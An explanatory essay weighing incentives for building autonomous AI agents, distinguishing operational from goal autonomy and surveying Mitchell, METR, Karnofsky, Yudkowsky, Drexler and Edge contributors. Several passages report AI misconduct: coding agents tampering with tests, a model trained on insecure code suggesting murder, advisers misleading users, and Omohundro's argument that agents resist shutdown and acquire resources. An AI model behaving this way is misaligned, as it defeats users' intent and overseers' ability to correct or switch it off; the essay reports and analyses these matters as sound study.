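# Incentives for and against building highly autonomous thinking machines

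## Two kinds of autonomy, and what counts as an incentive

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, plans steps toward it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies began to market such programs at the end of 2024. Writers disagree about whether anyone has good reason to build machines that think and act with great independence. Some think nobody needs such machines, so developers will build few of them. Others think profit and rivalry make them almost unavoidable.

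Much of the dispute arises because "autonomous" and "incentive" each have several meanings, and a claim can easily be true in one sense and false in another. "Autonomous" can describe a machine that works unattended on a job somebody gave it, or a machine with purposes of its own. "Incentive" can mean that a company would profit, that customers would pay, or that the world would be better off.

### From chatbot to agent

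A language model is a program that has learned, from a vast body of text, to predict which words come next. In a chatbot the model receives a message, produces a reply and stops. If the reply is a recipe, a person does the cooking. An agent contains the same sort of model, but a second program (engineers call it a scaffold) runs the model over and over and connects it to tools. Suppose a user wants to know why a web shop charges some customers twice:

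1. The user types the goal, and the scaffold passes it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a plan: read the payment code, reproduce the fault, fix it, run the tests.
3. The model writes out an action, say a command to open a file. It can only produce text, so the scaffold picks out the command and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the result (the file's contents, or an error message) to the text that the model reads next.
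5. The model reads everything so far and writes the next action, or declares the job done, which ends the loop.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reduce the loop to one line of schematic code that executes the next step while the program should continue. A chatbot's error stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but they point out that an agent's error feeds into its next step, so errors can cascade.

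The goal can be very broad. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, cites the instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A vaguer goal leaves more of the thinking to the machine.

### Capability, generality and the two autonomies

Capability is how well a system does a task, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Operational autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts toward a given goal without a person approving its steps. Goal autonomy is how much a system sets or changes its own goals instead of pursuing the ones people gave it.

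Capability and operational autonomy are only loosely linked. People often confuse the two, understandably, because a weak system left alone soon makes mistakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from a project of the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as something a developer chooses. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it works through sums in the background all day unsupervised.

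The organisation that deploys an agent also chooses how much it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out a five-level scale for what an organisation authorises an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do, and ties the permitted level to the accountability that the organisation will accept. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the result. A programmer can reverse a coding agent's changes to a stored program, but nobody can take back commands that a chemical plant has already carried out. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay on the lowest three levels.

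*Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) is the clearest source on goal autonomy. On Bruiger's account, a tool produces something for somebody else, and any priorities it shows are its programmers'. An organism maintains and reproduces itself, and it has its values because natural selection left only creatures with such values. Bruiger reserves "truly autonomous" for systems that, like organisms, have their own values and needs, and held in 2018 that no such AI existed.

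That standard is demanding, and it makes goal autonomy look all-or-nothing when it is probably a matter of degree. The agent in the web shop constantly sets itself small goals, such as finding the file or getting the test to run, but only to complete the repair, so they hardly count. An agent told to make money has to decide for itself what kind of business to run, which takes somewhat more goal autonomy. One that kept acquiring money after its owner told it to stop would have considerably more.

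Some cases fall between the two kinds of autonomy. Developers train a modern model partly by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward to a contract. Neither can cover every situation, so even when an agent is plainly optimising something, its makers cannot be sure what. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security holes into code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Nobody gave the model that end, and it would be odd to say that the model chose it. A developer who wants only operational autonomy might therefore end up with some of the other kind, even though no customer asked for it.

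### Two published scales

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into levels by what the model decides and what remains for a person to decide. They argue that developers should not build systems at the top level, because ceding more control to a system increases the risk to people.

| Level, from lowest | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
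| Router | Which path the program takes, and when | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step to take, when and how, and whether to go on | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* looks instead at the role left to the user. It shows that this role can change even when the model, the tools and the request (for research on generative AI in the United States) stay the same. A user who is an *operator* plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests searches and completes lines of code on request. A *collaborator* splits the plan with the agent and can take over any part. A *consultant* gives feedback on the agent's plan and can pause the work, but may be unable to take over. An *approver*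 hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The scales can give the same system different ratings. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs but asks permission before every command seems fully autonomous by the table's description, even though its user approves everything. In the text, Mitchell and colleagues narrow their top level to systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", so the rating depends heavily on what counts as a constraint. The calculator program is the opposite case, since it has almost nothing to decide but runs unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on which scale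 is used.

Neither scale measures goal autonomy, so neither has a level for a machine with purposes of its own. Even at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the schematic code takes the user's request as its input. On the other scale, an agent whose user only observes still starts from an order.

### How long a task an agent can finish alone

The usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's newest measurements, of 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human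 work week, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's page tracking these figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes warnings about how to interpret them. The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. Most of the tasks are self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. On its earlier set of tasks, METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable. The new set has longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models' main weakness was judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found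 that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

Figures from inside the companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, requires 80% success instead of 50% and finds that agents can handle tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, since the tasks and the estimates of human time differ. Still, "a work week" seems to mean a week of tidy, checkable software work with a 50% chance of success.

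### Four cases

A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off for years without human intervention. Self-regulating machines are ancient. Mitchell and colleagues mention a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built around 250 BCE, with a regulator that kept its flow constant. Operational autonomy depends on how much freedom a machine has as well as how long it runs unattended. A thermostat can run unattended for longer than any coding agent on the market, but it has almost no freedom because it can do only two things and a person sets the temperature. Nobody worries about leaving a machine unattended for a long time when it has so few ways to go wrong.

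A chess engine is extremely capable but has almost no generality. It finds moves that no grandmaster would have found, but it cannot change its goal. Its operational autonomy depends on how it is set up. When a player uses it to analyse a finished game, it is a tool AI, meaning a system that answers, predicts or recommends and leaves every action to a person. If the same engine is connected to an online account, it can play all night without a person making the moves.

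A coding agent left running overnight has as much operational autonomy as its owner allows. Its user asks for a program that passes its tests, and the agent completes hundreds of steps by morning. Its goal autonomy is low because every step serves the request, or at least its wording. An agent can satisfy the wording by tampering with the tests, and METR checks its own runs for such tricks, which researchers call reward hacks. An agent that cheats this way while its user sleeps has not acquired a purpose of its own in Bruiger's sense, but it has stopped doing what the user meant.

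Another case is a chatbot whose user follows all its advice, including on what to eat, how to answer a friend and whether to leave her job. The chatbot takes no action itself, so it belongs on the bottom level of Mitchell and colleagues' table. On the other scale, the user is an operator, formally in charge of everything, even though the machine is doing her thinking. *Defining AI Agents* notes a risk of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy, and this would be an extreme case.

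So worries about autonomy can arise without worries about dependence, and vice versa. A rule that a human must approve every action would restrain the coding agent but do nothing for the chatbot's user, who already approves every action. A programmer who delegates a great deal to the agent overnight may keep her judgment if she reads its work critically each morning. Whether people who hand over mental work (cognitive offloading) go on to lose the skill (deskilling) depends as much on them as on the machine.

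### Incentive, demand and need

A private incentive is what a developer or buyer gains or loses by building or using a system. Market demand is how much of a system customers will buy at a given price. Social need is the net gain to society as a whole, including externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction.

Private incentive, market demand and social benefit don't always occur together. A developer with no customers can still have a private incentive to build an agent if it speeds up the developer's own research. An AI tutor for children whose parents cannot pay would meet a need but find little demand. Demand can also conflict with social benefit. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level, and they point to real-world evidence from Germany, where petrol stations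 began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. If the software raises margins, the station owner has a reason to buy it and the vendor has a reason to build it, but the added expense falls on drivers, who have no part in that sale.

Bargaining agents could leave even their own buyers worse off. Hadfield and Koh start from the old result that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. With software, they can choose how desperate the negotiator is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller would part with a car for $8,000 and a buyer would pay up to $12,000, so that a sale creates $4,000 of gain. Two mild agents split it evenly. If the seller switches to an agent that refuses anything less than $3,000 of the gain, the buyer's mild agent settles for the remaining $1,000. If the buyer switches to a tough agent too, the two agents demand $6,000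 in total and there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh raise this "race to the bottom" as a danger and do not claim to have observed it. A buyer who knows that the seller's agent is tough does better with a mild one, but both sides might well pay for tough agents and lose the sale.

Externalities can be benefits too. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which shopping agents misjudge what their owners want, and these mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. Whether the externalities are harmful or beneficial, showing that society doesn't need a machine is not enough to show that nobody will build it. One would also have to show that no buyer would pay for it and that no developer wants it for its own use.

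## The argument that nobody needs a machine with purposes of its own

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists, philosophers and writers what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 of them replied, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected excerpts from the computer scientists' answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). Several of the essayists saw no use for a machine with a will of its own. None of them set this out as a formal argument, but their essays and a few later pieces supply the parts:

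1. People want problems solved. They do not want another party with its own aims.
2. A system that only serves the aims people give it can solve those problems.
3. Purposes of its own would make a machine less predictable, less obedient and harder to hold to account.
4. Developers build what people want.

If all four are true, developers have little reason to build machines with purposes of their own.

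This is an argument about goal autonomy, and what companies sell is operational autonomy. A firm that buys an agent to reconcile its accounts over the weekend wants nobody to have to sit beside it. It certainly doesn't want the agent to form a view on whether the accounts are worth keeping. The agent's maker could agree with every premise above and carry on selling. So even a sound version of the argument gives no reason to expect fewer machines that work unattended. (Whether customers would settle for a tool that only gives advice is another question.)

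### Who would want anything but a servant?

In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, the computer scientist Roger Schank (2015) wrote that everyone wants a personal servant. He expected that if engineers could build an intelligent machine that walked and talked, people would use it for housework. Human servants are sometimes annoying because they have needs that computers lack, and Schank saw no reason why anyone would give a robot the ability to form a union. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) wrote that the world already has a surplus of conscious agents, namely people, who can handle any tasks that should be reserved for such agents.

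In *Can Submarines Swim?*, the journalist William Poundstone (2015) accepted most of this argument, finding it far from clear that there would ever be a practical reason for a machine to have emotions or want civil rights. But he expected some people to want such a machine anyway. Honda, Sony and Hitachi were already spending heavily on cute robots with no concrete value beyond publicity, because technology enthusiasts had grown up with robots in films. He expected the technology to reach hobbyists as it got cheaper, and some of them to try to make a machine with a will. He also worried about what terrorists, rogue regimes and intelligence agencies might devise.

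The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery (2015) argued that the only rational motive for building thinking machines is to hand over tasks people would rather not do. But many of those tasks are social, and she thought a machine would need emotions of its own, including rage and jealousy, to do them well. She also expected people to want machines as sexual partners. Owners could ask for limits, such as a machine that never gets angry with them, but she thought other people would soon work out how to remove the limits to gain an advantage.

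Not all demand for autonomous machines is demand for machines that choose their own goals. An army wants a drone that keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio, but would consider it defective if it reconsidered which side to fight for. Companionship is harder to classify, because some buyers might place little value on affection from a machine that can't withhold it. But a company can sell them the appearance of choice far more easily than real choice.

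Curiosity is the clearest exception to this argument. In MIRI's excerpts, the roboticist Joshua Bongard imagined machines told to survive, reproduce and improve as best they can. He thought they would teach people more than any other machines about the ways an entity can think, though people would probably have very little time to learn from them. Few people would want such a machine, but one builder is enough for it to spread if it is software that anyone can copy.

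### Whether obedience limits ability

An essay on Edge compares AI to a powerful, versatile screwdriver. A system that vacuums living rooms has no desire of its own to do so, only the "want" that people build into it because they want the rooms vacuumed. Like Bruiger, the essay traces the desires to win and to dominate back to natural selection, which machines never went through. A machine might therefore match human intelligence and still have no direction except what somebody supplied. The writer Nicholas Carr, on his blog Rough Type (2015), considered the lack of a mind an advantage, since a computer calculates without fatigue or doubt.

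Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whose essay is also among MIRI's excerpts, expected AI to replace scientists, administrators and military strategists. But he described intelligence as a toolbox without motives of its own, and expected the machines' motives to be those of the organisations that used them, at least initially.

The orthogonality thesis, named by Nick Bostrom, holds that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. In *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, an essay written with help from the AI model Claude, Doug Smith accepts the thesis but argues that AI companies need something stronger. They need a system's goals to stay as people set them while its abilities keep growing. Smith doubts that this will happen, because questioning a goal is part of being competent. A good doctor, for example, tells a patient when the operation she came in for isn't the one she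 needs. Smith argues that a system that can evaluate options against a standard has most of what it needs to evaluate the standard too, so its makers would have to build a general evaluator that could evaluate everything except its own standard.

The example of the doctor doesn't quite prove the point. The patient asked for the operation because she wanted to be well, so the doctor is judging her request by her own aim. An assistant could do much of this without acquiring any aim of its own. Smith would answer that a system with this ability might also judge its own goals. Perhaps it might, but that is a conjecture about systems nobody has built. He calls the companies' project a gamble but doesn't claim it is impossible.

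### Punishing a machine

Dennett said that AI developers make "tools, not colleagues", and should go on doing so. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had called such machines "helpless by themselves". Dennett took this to mean that they were not agents at all, because nobody could persuade them of anything by giving them a reason. He thought that machines could in principle be agents, but that such machines were undesirable, partly because nobody could hold them to a promise.

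Dennett once challenged students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not as a stand-in for a human owner. The difficulty is in making a credible promise, not in understanding the clauses. A promise is credible only if whoever makes it has something to lose by breaking it, and Dennett thought a robot, like Superman, was too invulnerable for that. Prison would barely inconvenience it, unless its makers had installed a longing to wander that it couldn't switch off. Dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept the software. Dennett asked his readers to imagine people with weekly backups. Someone backed up on Friday night could dive off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill, then be restored on Sunday and watch the video.

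In *When Thinking Machines Break The Law* (2015), the security expert Bruce Schneier raised the same problem for criminal law, which works largely by deterrence. He saw no sense in fining or jailing a machine, and thought threatening to execute it would have no effect unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. His example is a bot that two Swiss artists wrote to spend $100 in bitcoin every week on a random item from an online black market. Its purchases included ten ecstasy tablets and a forged Hungarian passport.

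That bot had no purposes of its own and did exactly what its makers told it to do, yet the question of blame still came up. Part of the accountability problem therefore comes with operational autonomy, and would remain even if people built only tools. Dennett proposed a remedy that suits such tools. He wanted the state to license and bond the operators of AI systems, as it licenses pharmacists and crane operators, and to refuse a licence to anyone who couldn't spot a system's weaknesses. Goal autonomy makes the problem worse mainly because the operator can truthfully say that nobody gave the order.

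Hallevy, who wrote a book on robots and criminal liability, doesn't think punishment is hopeless. In a reply reposted in Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015), he pointed out that corporations aren't human either, yet they are subject to criminal law and have certain rights in return, such as the right to sue their own stockholders. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a fine on a corporation takes money from people who mind losing it. A machine might also mind if it needed money or continued operation to reach its goals. But then courts could threaten only machines that had a reason to resist being switched off, which counts against building them.

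How predictable people want AI to be depends on the task. The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli (2015), in *Self-Aware AI*, claimed that novel solutions are usually the last thing people want from AI, and gave the navigation of nuclear missiles as his example. That is true of missiles, but people who want a new drug or a mathematical proof are happy for an AI to use surprising methods, as long as it doesn't pursue surprising goals.

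### Goals that nobody ordered

Smith writes that an AI with purposes of its own is a liability rather than a product, because it can refuse and its owners might come to owe it something. He thinks commercial pressure and safety concerns both push developers toward AI that obeys. In the IEET interview *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, Schank similarly said that companies such as Google had not found it economically viable to imitate the human mind, and were more interested in advertising methods and self-driving cars. His account is now dated, since by 2025 Mitchell and colleagues described artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, as a direct goal of several companies. But an AI can be general without having goals of its own, so Smith's point about incentives still holds.

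But developers also build things that nobody wanted. *Remedies for Robots* (2019) opens with engineers training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. They rewarded successful flights, and the drone improved steadily until, to their bafflement, it began to turn away from the centre whenever it came near the edge. The model that was trained to write insecure code and went on to suggest an assassin is a more alarming case. The comparison with a screwdriver fails because screwdrivers aren't trained, and training can produce tendencies that nobody asked for, even though natural selection may have produced every desire that existed before computers.

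Some of these tendencies can look a lot like preferences. According to Smith, Anthropic found in tests that its models were averse to abusive users, although nobody had written a rule requiring this. The company then let the models end conversations with such users. Smith stresses that this was Anthropic's decision and that the company could withdraw the permission.

A machine that has only the goals people give it can still cause trouble. Steve Omohundro, in MIRI's excerpts, argues that most systems will meet their goals better if they avoid being switched off, gain computing power, copy themselves and acquire money. An agent told to run a shop at a profit can't do so after somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own survival. Strictly, this is not goal autonomy, since every step still serves the shop's owner, but the distinction would make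 no practical difference to someone trying to switch the agent off. But Omohundro's claim is about approximately rational systems that repeatedly improve themselves, so it doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary coding agent.

The computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, took the opposite view to Schank and Dennett, writing that "Machines that think will think for themselves." He expected them to be ambitious and hungry for power, and to design machines smarter than themselves. As precedents, he cited governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which developed goals that never quite matched their designers' intentions. Yet he observed that people couldn't feed seven billion without them. He expected thinking machines to be similar "only more so", and concluded that designers must build human values into them.

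Organisations are made up of people with their own ambitions, so it isn't surprising that their goals drift. Hillis gives no comparable reason why software should be ambitious. Still, many founders have ended up with a bureaucracy concerned mainly with its own budget, though none of them intended to create one. Hillis's example of organisations also counts against the idea that people have no use for anything with aims of its own. People have depended for centuries on institutions that are only partly obedient, because the alternative was to do without them.

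### Dobelli's thousand years

Dobelli divides AI into two kinds. "Humanoid Thinking" extends human thinking, as when software balances an electrical grid or recognises faces, and it pursues clear goals that people specify. "Alien Thinking" would be radically new and might conceivably take over the planet. He holds that people cannot construct it, because whatever they make will reflect their own goals and values. It would have to evolve, which requires things that copy themselves, variation among the copies, and selection. He then estimates how long that would take:

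1. Getting from complex cells to human thought took about two billion years and a large share of the living matter on Earth, some 500 billion tons of carbon. With a lot of luck it might have taken 200 million years.
2. The silicon equivalent would be 10^30 processors, each the size of a cell, competing all over the globe.
3. Electrons move faster than atoms, but cells do far more in parallel than a chip, and the machines would eventually have to move atoms too. So silicon would evolve at most 100 to 1,000 times faster than biology.
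4. That puts self-aware alien AI roughly a million years away.

The arithmetic roughly works. Two billion years divided by 1,000 is two million, and the 200 million years allowed for good luck would become 200,000, so "roughly a million" is fair if the fastest speed is right. Dobelli's claim that it won't happen in a thousand years then leaves a wide margin. The 10^30 looks too high, because 500 billion tons of carbon shared among that many cells gives each about half a trillionth of a gram, which is nearer to a bacterium than to the complex cells he has in mind. But nothing later in the estimate depends on that figure. Dobelli admits that the speed is a guess, and he bases it partly on a four-core chip, while the chips developers now use to train models do thousands of calculations at once.

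The two billion years are a much bigger problem, because that is how long evolution took when nobody was aiming at intelligence. Training is directed, since at each step the computer calculates how to adjust the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. The model also learns from a huge stock of human writing instead of starting from single cells. Dobelli considers whether a very clever Humanoid AI might design an alien one directly, but he dismisses the idea with a biologists' maxim, "Evolution is smarter than you are," which is a slogan and can't support a delay of a thousand years.

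The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2015) thought this evolution had already started, with a new replicator taking over digital machinery. Developers do copy models, vary them and keep the ones that do best. But people choose which models to keep based on how useful they are to them, which is more like breeding dogs than survival in the wild. For that to change, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin wrote in another of the Edge essays, machines would have to control their own supply of electricity and bandwidth, and their survival would have to depend on it. Those with a goal of improving themselves would then be the ones to last.

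Even if Dobelli is right about Alien Thinking, his conclusion that the danger lies in over-reliance on AI doesn't follow. He credits the point to Dennett, who feared in *The Singularity* (2015) that people would cede authority to clueless machines. But even a machine that Dobelli might call Humanoid, one that learned everything from human writing and has no self-awareness, could dangerously pursue something its makers never intended.

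Several of his expectations for Humanoid AI now look wrong. He wrote that its solutions would always fit a narrow domain, but one language model can now write code, plan a holiday and give marriage advice. He thought that people would understand either what these systems achieve or how they work inside, and that when the code became too tangled they would turn it off and write a more elegant version. A language model's abilities are stored in numbers set by training, which nobody can rewrite by hand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already warned, in the 2015 essay that MIRI excerpted, that people do not really understand how such systems produce their behaviour.

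He was too cautious about companions. He allowed "a couple of decades" for virtual psychotherapists and maybe spouses, but ten years later Mitchell and colleagues cited press reports of people falling in love with AI voices. His prediction that AI would have no concept of itself is harder to judge. Smith points out that developers train assistants to deny being persons, so an assistant's denial is poor evidence either way.

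### Not building them even if people want them

Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents whether or not anybody wants them. From product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, they identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage, then judged how the benefits and risks for each would change as people handed over more control. They concluded that more autonomy would worsen privacy, safety and security. Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code, which could open breaches that nobody foresaw.

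They concede that an agent might help a blind person on a busy staircase and that robots could defuse bombs. They also accept that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful, efficient and relevant to its user, and might produce new approaches to environmental problems. They report arguments for full autonomy too, including that such agents might teach researchers about human intelligence or make up for human irrationality, and that AGI might help with climate change and hunger. They answer that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. They find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents and prefer semi-autonomous ones.

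That finding is hard to reconcile with their concessions. They accept that an agent becomes more helpful at every level, and they give no reason why this should stop at the last one. They need to show that the final step adds more risk than benefit, but their analysis gives only the direction of each change, not its size. The possibility of catastrophic harm is probably a better defense of their conclusion, since a reader who accepts it may not need the sizes. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems and found the error.

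Advocates of autonomy can answer that people make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues themselves note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make human decisions inconsistent. A fair comparison would weigh the errors people catch against those they introduce, which requires more evidence than one false alarm. Another common complaint is that prohibitions hold back innovation. Mitchell, speaking on the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, says the innovation needed now is in guardrails, security and privacy.

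Smith has a moral worry about building ever more capable minds that never set their own ends. If developers can train a system not to want any standing of its own, it will sincerely report that it is content, and the training will have removed the evidence that anything was wrong. Dennett would avoid the problem by building only tools, which have no feelings to hurt. Smith isn't sure that will remain possible. His most hopeful comparison for such a mind is a guide dog, which lives well without choosing how it lives.

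Since Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't measure goal autonomy, a ban on its top level would not cover an agent with a fixed set of tools that had learned an unwanted goal in training. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) instead oppose fully autonomous AI, which they define as AI that can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight. Hardly any customer would miss such AI, so banning it should cost developers less than a limit on unattended work. But the ban would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can read the list of tools an agent may use, and no such list exists for the goals it has learned.

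## Why useful tools tend to be turned into agents

Buyers who don't want a machine with its own goals may still want one that acts for them. But a machine that only gives advice might serve them just as well. If so, developers would have little reason to sell agents, and nobody would have to worry about what goals an agent had picked up in training.

### A planner that only shows its plans

The best-known case for tools comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), he complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted that part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Gwern Branwen quotes the argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, then argues against it.

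Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky thought the program had no reason to trick her, because it wasn't trying to maximise anything. He described a tool and an agent as two versions of the same short program:

1. Calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time.
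2. In a tool, describe that action and its likely effects to the user. In an agent, carry it out.

He wrote that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so an AI with general human-level abilities could also run in tool mode. He expected it to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI running as an agent.

But if a tool differs from an agent in only one step, anyone who controls the program can replace that step. Developers build today's agents in almost exactly this way, using a scaffold to carry out what a chatbot would only have displayed.

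Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He doubted that describing a plan was as simple as it sounded. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its reason was a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, which nobody could read. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, Yudkowsky thought people would be unable to verify that the protein would fold as promised. A user who approves such a plan is trusting the tool, so her approval adds less safety than it seems to. He also didn't think that simply rewarding the tool for making users happy with the outcome would help, since misleading them might work better.

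### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a larger alternative, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He observed that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job requires every ability. Developers could therefore build many systems, each for a bounded job. One of those jobs would be developing new systems, so the collection could grow until it covered everything a general agent could do. Engineers could test each system separately and use one to criticise another's proposals.

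Drexler applied this to the well-known worry that a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He pointed out that medical research involves very different jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, choosing between proposals and treating patients. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of several of these jobs. He found it hard to imagine developers treating them all as one task for one generic system to learn.

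Drexler also had a partial answer to the worry about misleading advice, which was to score each plan as if the client had already accepted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan A is worth 10 to a client who follows it, and she is 90% likely to follow it. Plan B is worth 15, but it sounds so unpleasant that she is only 50% likely to follow it. An adviser trained to get the best results will recommend A, which scores 9 on average against 7.5 for B. It could do better still by manipulating her into accepting B. Under Drexler's scoring, B wins by 15 to 10, and the adviser gains nothing by persuading her. He admitted that the market might not reward this, because developers who compete for customers may do better with appealing advice than with good advice.

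Drexler's services include agents, provided they are stable and have bounded tasks. What he thought had no compelling value was a general agent that modifies itself and pursues goals of its own in the world. So his position is much closer to the claim that nobody needs goal autonomy than to the claim that advice is enough, and the sale of coding agents doesn't refute it. (Like Dobelli's narrow AI, his specialised components have since lost ground to general language models.)

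He accepted that people would hand over some decisions in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where anyone who waits for a human to choose may lose. But he thought strategy was different, because an AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry can pick from a list. American strategists have revised their nuclear plans over decades, and those plans still allow very fast counterstrikes.

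Still, Drexler thought that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to. The services he described would make them easier to build. He later described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated", in a remark quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

### The person as the slowest part

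Karnofsky had also suggested that AI would naturally develop as a source of advice, because most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking permission, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of telling workers how to move their arms. People notice the software that consults them, but he thought getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little to be worthwhile.

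Branwen thinks customers rarely want advice and would rather buy an agent that does a whole job than a tool that does part of it. A driver who gets directions from Google Maps, for example, would rather reach her destination without having to drive.

He also argues that removing the person becomes more valuable as the machine improves. His example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However much engineers speed up the program, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can run.

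Suppose an agent has a task of 200 steps and takes 10 seconds per step. Without supervision, it finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking and approving each step, that adds 400 minutes, and the task takes 7 hours and 13 minutes. Even if the agent worked instantly, the task would still take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The person also loses most of a working day, which is probably worth more to her than the task.

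She might instead approve only the steps that could do serious damage, such as deleting files or sending money. If ten of the 200 steps need approval, her approvals take 20 minutes and the whole task takes 53. The table also shows what happens when the agent becomes ten times faster.

| What the person approves | Agent takes 10 seconds a step | Agent takes 1 second a step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
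| Ten risky steps | 53 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Every step | 7 hours 13 minutes | 6 hours 43 minutes |

When a person has to approve the risky steps, the slower agent takes 1.6 times as long as it would alone, which many buyers would accept. The faster agent takes seven times as long as it would alone. The person does the same work in both cases, but she looks much more like an obstacle with the faster agent.

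Somebody also has to decide which steps are risky. Suppose a filter catches nine of the ten risky steps and wrongly flags one harmless step in twenty. The person then has 18 or 19 approvals to give, the slower agent needs about 70 minutes, and one risky step still runs without approval. These times also apply only if she is at her desk. If the agent reaches a risky step at midnight while she is asleep, waiting for that one approval can take longer than the other 199 steps combined.

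Drexler addressed the problem of delay by distinguishing between participating in a process and guiding or monitoring it. In basic research on AI technology, he wrote, people could set objectives and watch for trouble without taking part in each step. A programmer can do something similar by reading the log while her agent works. This doesn't slow the agent, but it protects her only if she can stop the agent quickly enough or undo what it did.

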